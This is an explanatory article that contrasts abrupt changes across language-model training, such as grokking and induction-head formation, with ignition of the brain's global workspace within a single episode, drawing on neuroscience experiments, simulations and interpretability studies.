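# Sudden changes in AI training and ignition in a global workspace: why they are different phenomena

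## How a language model is trained and how it is run

Large language models are neural networks, programs built from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that predict how a text continues. Researchers often report sudden changes in what these models can do. A model that has failed at a task for much of its training starts to succeed within a short stretch, or a large model does what smaller versions of it cannot. Neuroscientists who study awareness also report sudden change. According to global workspace theory, an account of how the brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning, a sight or a sound reaches awareness through *ignition*, an abrupt surge of activity within a fraction of a second. Researchers in both fields publish graphs with a steep step in the middle and describe the step in terms borrowed from physics and mathematics. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues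 at the AI company Anthropic described something like a global workspace inside a language model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, so both kinds of graph can now come from the same model.

### Training

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) gives the example of the five-token opening "The capital of Germany is". A good model assigns the highest probability to "Berlin" as the next token, a much smaller one to "Bonn" and a smaller one still to "Paris". For any input, the model outputs a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically of around 100,000.

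Between the opening and the probabilities lies a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers that the program multiplies by are the *weights*. They start out random, and so do the predictions. Training improves them with existing text, where the right continuation is always at hand. The *loss* at each token measures how badly the model predicted it:

loss = −ln P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

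If the next word in the text is "Berlin", a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 for that word, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Averaging the loss over a large body of text gives a single score for the model's current weights.

Each weight has a slope, the amount by which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output and computes all the slopes together. The program then moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

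w → w − ε · ∂(loss)/∂w

The learning rate ε sets how far the weights move in one gradient step, and training repeats this step many thousands of times. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights so that others could study the training process. Each model trained for 143,000 steps, with about 2.1 million tokens per step.

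A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 for each model: one before the first step, one at each of steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps. Every checkpoint is a complete working model, so a researcher can give the same test to all 154 and plot the scores in order. A jump in the plot might be an accident of one run, so repeat runs matter. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs at five of the smaller sizes, with different starting weights and a different order of training text. Training followed a highly consistent course across these runs, apart from some outliers.

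### Running

When a trained model runs, it carries out a *forward pass*. Each input token is first converted to a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. This list starts the *residual stream*, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. The stream goes through a stack of layers, 36 in the largest Pythia model, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the stream as a shared memory because layers add to it without overwriting it, so a late layer can use what an early layer put there.

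Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the standard layer as two additions, where *h* is the stream and ℓ the number of the layer:

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms the stream at each position separately. Information moves between positions only through the *attention heads*. A head computes three short lists from the stream at every position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, and converts the matches into proportions that add up to one. Then it mixes the values in those proportions and adds the mixture to the stream. In Hohm's example, a head at "is" could fetch information from the stream at "Germany" this way.

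After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs another pass, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes.

The weights usually stay fixed while the model is running. The *activations*, which are the numbers the model computes afresh from each input, vary. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the Anthropic work, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that Anthropic's model Claude differs from any animal in that its long-term connections do not change as a result of a conversation. A chatbot can still use a name or a rule that the user gave it ten messages ago, because attention gives it access to the earlier tokens. The next conversation starts without those tokens unless an outside program feeds them back in as text.

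Gurnee and colleagues describe the "two time dimensions" of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Information moves up through the layers and along the text from earlier tokens to later ones. Both happen at run time, within an *episode*, the processing of one input from arrival to response. Training time is separate and advances only when the weights change.

### Four axes on which a curve can look sharp

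Graphs that show a steep step in some measurement of a language model usually plot that measurement against one of four quantities.

| Horizontal axis | What differs between neighbouring points | The weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training step | The checkpoint | Change from point to point |
| Model scale | The whole network, with its own training run | Differ, and so does their number |
| Layer depth | How far one forward pass has got | Stay fixed |
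| Input strength | The input | Stay fixed |

Barez and colleagues give the in-context learning score as an example of a quantity that changes suddenly across training steps. The score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, so it isolates how much a model gains from the additional text. It changes abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying, form in the same window, while the overall loss shows only a small bump. Training time and run time are easy to confuse in this example because in-context learning happens at run time, with fixed weights, but the abrupt change in it happens across training.

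How sharp such a change looks depends partly on how often researchers saved the model's weights. With one checkpoint every thousand steps, as in Pythia, only one would fall inside that window, at about 4.2 billion tokens. A change that took several hundred gradient steps could happen entirely between two neighbouring checkpoints, and it would then appear on the plot as a single jump.

Biderman and colleagues tested whether language models do better on questions whose terms occur often in their training text. In models with 2.8 billion weights or more, this correlation appeared after 65,000 steps, 45 per cent of the way through training. It remained largely absent from smaller models. A plot of the correlation against model size at a late checkpoint would therefore show it nearly absent in small models and present in large ones. Each point on that plot is a different network, so the plot does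 not show a change within any one network. The best-known plots of this type concern "emergent abilities", which small models lack and large ones have.

The step in a plot against layer depth occurs within a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues developed a method to identify, at each layer, the words that the stream makes the model more likely to produce. They counted how often one of the top words matched the model's actual prediction. The match rate was near zero through most of the early layers, rose slowly through the middle ones and jumped steeply in the last few.

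To vary input strength, the same researchers made ambiguous inputs by blending two countries. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's starting list of numbers with a mix of two countries' lists. They varied the mix from entirely one country to entirely the other, for sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences. In the early layers, the activations changed roughly in proportion to the mix. From about a third of the way through the layers, they stayed close to those for one country until the mix reached a threshold, then switched sharply to those for the other. Each point on that curve comes from a separate run of the network, with the same weights every time.

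### The global workspace and conscious access

Neuroscientists also look for ignition by varying the strength of the input, and the theory that predicts it goes back to a 1988 book by the psychologist Bernard Baars. Dehaene and Naccache describe the brain as containing many specialised processors, for vision, language or movement, that work fast, in parallel and largely in isolation. Most of what they do never reaches awareness. The *global workspace* is a store of limited capacity whose current content is available to all of them at once. With Jean-Pierre Changeux, Dehaene and Naccache proposed that it consists of neurons with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. Because the workspace holds so little, one content can keep another out, and people absorbed in a task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. Other theories explain awareness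 differently.

*Conscious access* means that a content has become available for report, reasoning and the control of action. It is a functional notion, and an experimenter establishes it by finding out what a person or a system can do with the content. Felt experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like to see red or to be in pain. Its relation to access is disputed, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is a matter of its entering the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", and they expect the puzzle of felt experience to dissolve once science has explained access in enough detail. They also expect critics to object that findings about access have no bearing on felt experience. Both sides can still agree on whether a given content has become available. A test for ignition needs only that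 agreement, so it leaves the question of felt experience open.

### Phase transitions and bifurcations

In Hohm's example, a bucket of water left outside on a winter day freezes once its temperature falls below 0°C. Cooling the water from 20°C to 18°C changes it very little, but cooling it from 1°C to −1°C turns all of it to ice. An abrupt change like this in a system's collective state is called a *phase transition*. It happens when the *control variable*, the quantity being varied (here, temperature), passes a critical value. The change is abrupt relative to temperature, but the bucket may still take all night to freeze.

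The strict definition is more demanding. It requires a true break in a thermodynamic quantity, such as the free energy, or in that quantity's rate of change. Hohm shows why no finite system has one. The free energy derives from a sum over all the states *x* that the system can be in,

Z(β) = Σ exp(−β E(x)),

where E is the energy of a state and β the inverse of temperature. With finitely many states this is a finite sum of smooth functions, and so it is smooth. A break can appear only in the limit of infinitely many components. The bucket holds some 10²⁵ molecules, which makes its curve so steep near freezing point that for practical purposes it is broken.

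Philosophers of physics have tried to extend the definition to finite systems, with mixed success. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) discusses the proposal that a finite system has a phase transition whenever its infinite counterpart has such a break. Under this proposal, even a very small system can have a transition, and it is unclear where the transition occurs. The peak of the heat capacity gives a different location from other measures, and all of these locations shift with the size of the system.

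Neural networks are even further from the textbook case of a phase transition. A network with twelve billion weights has far fewer parts than a material with 10²⁵ molecules. *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024) adds that networks are not in equilibrium, and that phase transitions are less well defined out of equilibrium. Researchers still use the term for neural networks. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe how training time or model scale can play the role of temperature, and how a measure such as accuracy on new examples can play the role of the material's state. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or internals, and do not assume that the shift is discontinuous. In papers on language models, the term is usually best read in that loose sense.

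A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states as a control variable changes. For example, a plastic ruler pressed lightly from both ends has one resting state, which is straight. Past a certain pressure, the straight position becomes unstable and the ruler bows left or right, so it has two stable resting states instead of one. A bifurcation does not require an infinite limit and can occur in a single ruler. Over many attempts, the outcomes fall into two clusters with nothing in between, a pattern statisticians call *bimodal*. Dehaene and Naccache use the word "bifurcation" for ignition.

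In grokking, a network moves late and abruptly from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. Without labels, a curve of grokking and a curve of ignition in a human brain could be hard to tell apart. Their shape can't establish whether they show the same kind of event. That depends on what varied along the horizontal axis, what stayed fixed, and what jumped.

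## Ignition: a threshold crossed within one episode

In experiments that vary the strength of a stimulus, brain activity jumps about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus, according to Dehaene and Naccache. They describe the jump as nonlinear, so near the threshold a slightly stronger stimulus can produce a much larger response. The activity amplifies itself and continues after the stimulus ends. It also spreads widely, through the prefrontal cortex and many connected circuits, and back into the circuits that first processed the stimulus.

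Ignition is also competitive. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, describe it as the sudden activation of the workspace neurons that code for one content, while inhibition suppresses the rest. It therefore differs from activity everywhere at once, which Dehaene (2026) remarks in *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience* would be epilepsy. On his account, what a person is aware of depends on which workspace neurons are active, so seeing a face and seeing a house involve the same kind of event in different sets of neurons.

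### From stimulus to broadcast

When a picture reaches the eye, activity passes from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to areas that respond to more complex features. This *feedforward sweep* takes roughly 100 milliseconds. It happens whether or not the person consciously sees the picture, and a stronger picture produces a larger and longer sweep.

The higher areas have connections running back to the lower ones. In computer simulations that Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues published from 2003 onwards, these connections caused the advancing wave to amplify its own inputs. More input increased activity in the higher areas, which increased the feedback. If the wave was strong enough, this loop sustained itself without further input from the stimulus; otherwise, the activity faded within a fraction of a second. The loop creates the threshold, so the stimulus itself does not have to be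 abrupt.

Some evidence suggests that the feedback helps cause perception rather than just accompanying it. Mashour and colleagues cite experiments on mice in which researchers silenced the feedback from a motor area to the area for touch. The early response to a touch remained, but the late one weakened, and the mice stopped using touch to guide their behaviour.

Ignition amplifies one content and suppresses its rivals. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated a network with spontaneous background activity and saw the sudden ignition of "one out of many possible coherent states". While one content occupies the workspace, another may be delayed in entering it. According to Mashour and colleagues, a second task can delay awareness of a stimulus by much more than 300 milliseconds. They also describe experiments in which a cue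 given as late as 900 milliseconds after a faint flash made people see a flash they would otherwise have missed. The time a stimulus takes to reach the workspace therefore varies around the usual figure of 250 milliseconds.

Once a content has won, long-range connections *broadcast* it to processors for speech, memory and movement. Sanchez and colleagues found one sign of this broadcast in a 2019 experiment, where they could tell from activity in visual areas whether a person had detected a sound.

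Dehaene calls the ignited state *metastable*, meaning that it holds steady for a while and then ends. He expects it to last at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and longer when a task requires the person to keep working with the content.

### Masked digits

A digit that flashes on a screen for 16 milliseconds is easy to see if nothing follows it. If other shapes, called a mask, appear around it soon afterwards, people often report seeing no digit. Experimenters can finely control the digit's visibility by varying the delay before the mask, without changing the digit itself. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, tested twelve participants with six delays from 16 to 100 milliseconds, in random order. After each trial, participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than five, guessing if necessary, and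 then rated its visibility by moving a cursor along a 21-position scale. Meanwhile, 128 electrodes on the scalp recorded electrical activity.

The participants' ratings fell into two clusters, one at "not seen" and one near "maximal visibility", even though they could put the cursor anywhere and the instructions asked them to be as precise as possible. Lengthening the delay mostly changed how many trials fell into each cluster. The share of seen trials rose most steeply between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds, and the average threshold was 44 milliseconds.

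A brain wave called the N1, which peaks about 170 milliseconds after the digit, had nearly the same size at all delays, even those at which people almost never saw the digit. The N2, about 60 milliseconds later, grew as the delay lengthened, but without the steep step between 33 and 66 milliseconds seen in the visibility reports. Only the P3, a broad wave that peaks at about 370 milliseconds, had the same S-shaped curve as those reports. The brain responses for the different delays began to separate sharply 270 to 300 milliseconds after the digit.

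Longer delays also change the stimulus, so the researchers made a second comparison with the delay fixed at 50 milliseconds. Nine participants had both seen and missed the digit on enough of these trials to be included. Their brain activity was the same for seen and missed digits until about 270 milliseconds. After that, the seen digits produced a larger P3. Since the display was identical, the difference must have arisen in the brain.

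At the 50-millisecond delay, missed digits produced a small, brief response even in the late P3 period, and participants who reported seeing nothing did better than chance at comparing the digit with five. Dehaene therefore says in his 2026 lecture that the all-or-none separation holds only as a first approximation. An unseen stimulus may pass through nearly all the same processing steps as a seen one, but with less activity and for less time.

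Del Cul and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics were weak enough to allow a false positive. Two separate analyses identified the P3, which makes that unlikely. A harder problem is that participants had to report on every trial, so the late activity might reflect the decision about what to answer.

### The same sound, heard and not heard

An S-shaped average has another weakness as evidence of a bifurcation, because two different patterns of response can produce it. If average brain activity rises steeply as a sound gets louder, every sound near the threshold might produce a middling response. Or each sound might produce either a high or a low response, with high responses becoming more common as the volume rises. Only the second pattern involves a bifurcation. Claire Sergent and her colleagues built an experiment around this ambiguity.

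The variation between trials can separate them. Let *p* be the share of trials that end in the high state, *d* the gap between the two states, and σ² the variance within each state. The variance across all trials is then

σ² + p(1 − p)d²

The second term is zero when all trials end in the same state and largest when they split evenly. With a gap of 10 units and a standard deviation of 2 within each state, the overall standard deviation is 5.4 at an even split and 2.4 when one trial in fifty ends in the high state. A bifurcation should therefore produce more variability at the threshold than for sounds that are clearly audible or clearly inaudible.

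In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report* (2021), Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues played two French vowels to twenty listeners in continuous noise. The vowels were played at five loudness levels around the threshold, with 160 trials per level in each of two sessions. In the active session, listeners named the vowel and rated how audible it was. In the passive session, on another day, they heard the same sounds but had no task involving them. Between sounds, they answered quiz questions or responded to a green circle.

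In the active session, audibility ratings near the threshold again fell into two clusters, and the bulge in variability appeared in all twenty listeners. Brain activity showed the same bulge, but only from about 250 milliseconds. Before that, the average response already rose nonlinearly with loudness while the variability stayed flat or rose steadily, so even in the brain, a nonlinear response alone is not ignition.

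The researchers then fitted a one-state and a two-state model to the individual trials. For most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds, the probability that the two-state model was the better description for more of the population than its competitors was above 95 per cent. Before and after that period, the one-state model did better. They also used the two-state model to predict which sounds a listener had reported hearing. Given one heard and one unheard trial, it would rank them correctly more than three times out of four, even though it had been fitted without the listeners' answers.

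The P3 disappeared in the passive session. This counts against earlier versions of workspace theory, which took the P3 as a signature of conscious access, and suggests that part of the late activity in the masking experiment came from the task. Other late activity and the bulge in variability remained. The bulge had moved to somewhat louder sounds, as one would expect when people are not paying attention to them.

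The listeners were occasionally asked what was on their mind. They chose "the sound" 19 per cent of the time, and brain activity 250 to 700 milliseconds after the last sound before the question predicted when they would. The passive session was therefore not entirely free of reports. But the question came at random and long after this activity, so the activity is hard to explain as preparation for an answer. Seven additional people who took part only in a passive session showed similar late activity.

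The experiment is less conclusive about how far the activity spreads when nobody has to respond. Electrodes on the scalp locate sources poorly, and Sergent and colleagues accept that the passive activity might come from the temporal lobes alone. They propose instead that a broad network, excluding the decision-making areas, still shares the sound for several hundred milliseconds. They call this network a "global playground" and suggest that it becomes a global workspace when there is a task.

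### A simulated cortex with two resting states

A simulation of the macaque cortex may help explain how the same sound could lead to two such different outcomes. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) simulated 40 cortical areas, using measurements of the connections between them. They fed a small current into V1 for 50 milliseconds and added random noise. Activity in V1 rose roughly in proportion to the current and died away soon after the current stopped.

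In a prefrontal area known as 9/46d, by contrast, activity either reached a high level or fell back at around 200 milliseconds. Across the frontal and parietal areas that ignited, neurons fired about 40 times a second in the high state and no more than about five times a second after a failed ignition. The researchers counted a high state in 9/46d as a detection. A stronger current made detections more frequent, along an S-shaped curve, but did not change the level of activity that 9/46d reached in a detection.

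To find out why, they reduced the model to a single area with one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. Without a stimulus, this circuit has two stable resting states, one with low activity and one with high. An unstable point separates them. Activity below this point falls back to the low state, and activity above it climbs to the high state.

The circuit starts in the low state. When the stimulus arrives, the low valley and the ridge vanish, and activity moves towards the high state, the only one left. Noise makes activity move faster on some trials than on others. After 50 milliseconds the stimulus stops, and the low valley and the ridge return. If activity has already passed the point where the ridge reappears, it continues to the high state and the circuit ignites; otherwise it drops back to the low state. A stronger stimulus pushes the circuit harder, so activity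 is more likely to pass that point before the stimulus stops.

This is a bifurcation, like that of the bending ruler. The input is the control variable, and as it changes, the number of stable states goes from two to one and back to two within a twentieth of a second. The simulated connections stay the same. Detected and missed stimuli of the same strength differ only in the random noise.

The researchers chose settings that gave area 9/46d two stable states to reproduce earlier experimental findings, so the simulation is not independent proof that real brains have two such states. The simulation did lead them to a prediction that could have failed. For ignition to work at realistic speeds, the share of slow receptors (NMDA) relative to fast ones (AMPA) had to fall from sensory areas to higher ones, whereas research on working memory had suggested the reverse. Measurements from 109 regions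 of the macaque cortex showed the predicted fall, with a correlation of −0.81 between a region's share of slow receptors and its place in the hierarchy.

The model explains the start of ignition better than its end. Its high state lasts until the trial ends or the researchers switch off a simulated vigilance signal, but in the listeners, the two-state pattern had disappeared by about 700 milliseconds.

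### What changes from one trial to the next

The connections between neurons in a living brain are always changing, but slow changes in them cannot explain why a person sees one digit and misses the next. Del Cul and colleagues mixed their delays at random over 592 trials, and throughout the experiment participants saw some digits with a 50-millisecond delay and missed others with the same delay. A lasting change in the connections would have made seeing the digits more or less common from some point on. The connections are effectively fixed during a single trial.

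Momentary activity varies, and this affects the outcome. In 2018, van Vugt and colleagues recorded from the visual and prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had learned to report faint spots of light with an eye movement. A monkey's state before the spot appeared, including its motivation and the firing rates of its neurons, partly predicted whether it would report the spot. Sometimes the monkeys reported a spot when there was none, and on those trials the prefrontal cortex had ignited without one. High firing rates beforehand made such false alarms more likely, apparently because they brought the neurons closer to the threshold.

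The brain may or may not ignite on each new trial. Sergent's experiment played listeners 800 vowels in each session, and hearing one did not guarantee that they would hear the next one at the same loudness. The ignited state is temporary, and the next sound has to cross the threshold again.

Ignition also has a particular content, and a full description of it includes that content. Dehaene describes a 2021 experiment in which Levinson and colleagues showed people faint pictures of animals, faces, objects and houses, each adjusted so that people recognised it about half the time. When someone recognised a picture, activity rose across visual, frontal and parietal areas, and the researchers could tell the picture's category from the activity in all of the cortical regions involved.

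### Whether awareness requires ignition

Some researchers accept that these late events occur but doubt that awareness depends on them. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme argues that feedback loops within the visual cortex, which start earlier, are enough for felt experience, and that the wider loops add only access. Del Cul and colleagues reply that the early visual responses in their experiment did not differ between seen and missed digits. This settles the question only if people had no experience of the digits they reported not seeing, which is the point in dispute. Mashour and colleagues say that Lamme's proposal will remain untested until someone finds a way to produce experience without access.

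In 2025, a large collaboration set up to test rival theories reported a general lack of ignition when a stimulus disappeared (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Workspace theory implies that if people notice a picture has vanished, this new content should ignite the workspace too. The collaboration also found that the prefrontal cortex represented certain dimensions of conscious experience only to a limited extent.

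Dehaene still holds that ignition accompanies every conscious perception, and that it lasts longer when the person has to use the content. On that view, a disappearance that calls for no response might cause only a brief ignition, which would be easier to miss. He also cites the passive listening results as evidence that ignition does not depend on report. He co-authored the masking study and the simulation, so much of the case for ignition comes from the theory's own supporters.

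Klatzmann and colleagues point out that their mechanism could be right even if the theory is wrong. If ignition had nothing to do with conscious access, the cortex would still produce these sudden, widespread bursts of activity, and a brief bifurcation might still explain them.

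## Grokking and induction heads: sharp changes across training

In Klatzmann and colleagues' simulated cortex, activity jumps from one state to another while the connections stay the same, whereas a neural network that groks a rule or forms induction heads does so by changing its connections over thousands or even hundreds of thousands of gradient steps. Researchers understand grokking and the formation of induction heads in unusual detail, including what happens inside the network while its scores stay flat.

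### Half of a division table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables, such as the one for division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and every result is the remainder after dividing by 97. So 2 × 50 = 100 counts as 3, and 3 ÷ 2 is therefore 50. The researchers trained the network on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries and tested it on the other half. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits to show that 51 comes after 50, so it had to find the structure of the table from the entries alone.

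The network answered the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 gradient steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only at nearly a million. The loss on this unseen half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000. That would have been a good reason to stop the run early, because it is normally a sign that a network is memorising its training examples and will not improve on others.

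How sudden the improvement looks depends on the axis. These plots usually use a logarithmic scale, on which the stretch from 100,000 steps to a million is as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. The curve looks steep between 100,000 and a million steps, but that stretch contains nine-tenths of the training. The delay is a more robust finding than the suddenness. The network needed roughly a thousand times as many steps to solve the unseen half as to fit the half it trained on.

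The delay also depends on the amount of training data. In a task about combining permutations of five objects, when the network trained on about 25 to 30 per cent of the table, one per cent less data raised the median time to near-perfect accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves tended to rise together, with little delay. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network did not find the rule in the steps allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table. The most helpful setting was *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes the researchers tried.

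### Addition on a circle

Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what the circle was for in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 per cent, but accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly the same level only after around 10,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here was also one gradient step because the network processed the whole set at once.

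A clock adds modulo 12. If the hand starts at 9 and moves on by 5 hours, it points to 2. The network does the same with 113 positions. It first converts each number *a* into the coordinates of a point on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number *k* is a frequency: it sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates of the two inputs to get those of their sum:

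cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)). The cosine is 1 when *c* is the correct answer and lower for all other answers.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. The main network in the study used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, the correct answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

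Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been making performance slightly worse. The trained network thus adds two numbers in a single forward pass, using the same rotation for pairs in the training set and pairs outside it.

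Other networks may solve the task differently. Nanda and colleagues found much the same algorithm when they varied the number of layers, the modulus and the amount of data. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different circuits.

### Progress during the plateau

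Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in the network at earlier points in training, and they defined two measures to do so. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it shows how well the addition circuit would do without the rest of the network. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network can do from memory.

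| Stage | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network shifts from answering the training questions from memory to computing the answers, even though the ordinary loss curves are flat. The excluded loss rises because the network relies less and less on memory. By the end of this stage the addition circuit exists, but the remains of the memorised answers still interfere with it on unseen pairs. The loss on those pairs drops suddenly when the remains disappear.

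Weight decay explains why the memorised answers disappear. The addition circuit works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Once the training loss is close to zero, the pressure towards smaller weights first builds up the circuit and then removes the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two-layer networks, where grokking also has three stages and weight decay prunes the frequencies that the network does not need.

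Weight decay can't explain every case of grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning a pressure towards simpler solutions. But Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, although it took nearly a million steps. Nanda and colleagues cite a proposal that instabilities in the training algorithm itself can produce a similar pressure.

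In grokking, the control variable is the training step, the weights change, and accuracy on unseen examples jumps. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the underlying change is gradual and only its effect on test accuracy is sudden. Their measures depend on hindsight, because nobody knew which five frequencies to track until the network had finished training. They also concede that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

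### Is grokking a phase transition?

Smooth progress over training time does not rule out a phase transition, just as a bucket of water can take all night to freeze. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated the training fraction, which is the share of the addition table that the network trains on, as the counterpart of temperature, and the modulus as the size of the system. They trained 50 networks on addition for each combination of 13 prime moduli and ten training fractions, for a total of 6,500 networks.

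At the end of each network's training, the researchers gave it pairs that it had not trained on and measured how much of the variation in its activations lay along five main directions. This share is low in a disorganised network and high in one that has learned a compact structure such as Nanda's circles.

In small physical systems, even a true phase transition looks gradual. It becomes steeper as the system grows, and suitable statistics give the same transition point at different sizes. Bi and colleagues found both signs. The change became steeper with larger moduli, and their statistic put the critical fraction at about 0.39. A second experiment, with six primes up to 397, put it at about 0.42 and narrowed the spread of the estimates. They also measured how much the 50 networks with identical settings differed. At a true transition, the peak of these differences should keep growing with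 system size, whereas in a smooth crossover it should level off. Continued growth fitted the results much better, although they compared it with only one simple formula for levelling off.

They could not establish what kind of transition grokking was. Freezing is a *first-order* transition, in which two states coexist at the critical point. If grokking were also first-order, networks trained at the critical fraction should fall into two groups. One statistic suggested two groups for the largest primes, but the networks formed a single cluster. Sergent and colleagues also looked for two groups, but they compared repeated sounds played to the same listener, whereas here each data point is a separately trained network.

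Bi and colleagues' result is about how much data a network needs. They measured every network at the end of training, so they did not test whether anything changes sharply during training, and their result does not explain the long delay.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) keeps training time as the control variable. It feeds the slopes of all the weights at one moment into a model from earthquake research. Weights with the largest slopes pass part of their value to their neighbours on a random graph, which can push the neighbours over a threshold too and create a cascade. Across networks of different sizes, the largest cascade grows roughly as N^D, where N is the number of weights. Random slopes give D = 1. In networks learning addition modulo 59, D was 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it, while D stayed above 1 in networks that never grokked.

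Wang (2026) reports in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* that for XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, D moved the other way, from 0.90 to 1.20. Wang takes both crossings as evidence of a shared critical state. The opposite directions alone don't count against this, since water expands when it freezes and most liquids shrink. But the XOR networks trained on all four possible inputs, so there was nothing new for them to generalise to. The crossing in the addition task is also visible only when Wang lines up the runs by the moment each one grokked, and not against ordinary training time.

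### Why the delay is so long

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a network can get trapped in a poor solution because a barrier separates it from a better one. They work with networks that only multiply matrices, which are simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the data contain a feature of strength η, and the network uses it with strength *s*. With three layers and a penalty β on large weights, this feature contributes the following to the loss:

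½(s − η)² + (β/2)s^(2/3)

When *s* is close to zero, using the feature slightly more raises the penalty faster than it reduces the error, so ignoring the feature is a stable solution. For moderate values of β, there is a second, better solution near *s* = η, with a ridge between the two. This is similar to the simulated prefrontal circuit, except that here the weights have to cross the ridge.

Noise can push them across. Most training uses small random batches of examples, so each step follows a slightly inaccurate slope. Ersoy and Wiesner expect the average waiting time τ to follow a law from chemistry,

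ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T,

where ΔE is the effective height of the barrier and T the amount of noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. They varied the learning rate, and the waiting times fitted the law closely (R² = 0.991). In one experiment, a trapped network waited about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly found the better solution. A network with ordinary random starting weights found it in about ten.

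The main weakness of the evidence is that the experiments do not show that ordinary training leads to the poor solution. The trapped networks were delayed so long because the researchers had deliberately started them there. Nanda and colleagues' results are also hard to explain on this account. Their networks grokked even though they processed the entire training set at every step and so had no batch noise. A trapped network should also make no progress until it escapes, but Nanda and colleagues saw the addition circuit grow throughout the plateau. Ersoy and Wiesner allow that "grokking" may name several mechanisms that look alike, which seems the most natural way to reconcile the two sets of findings.

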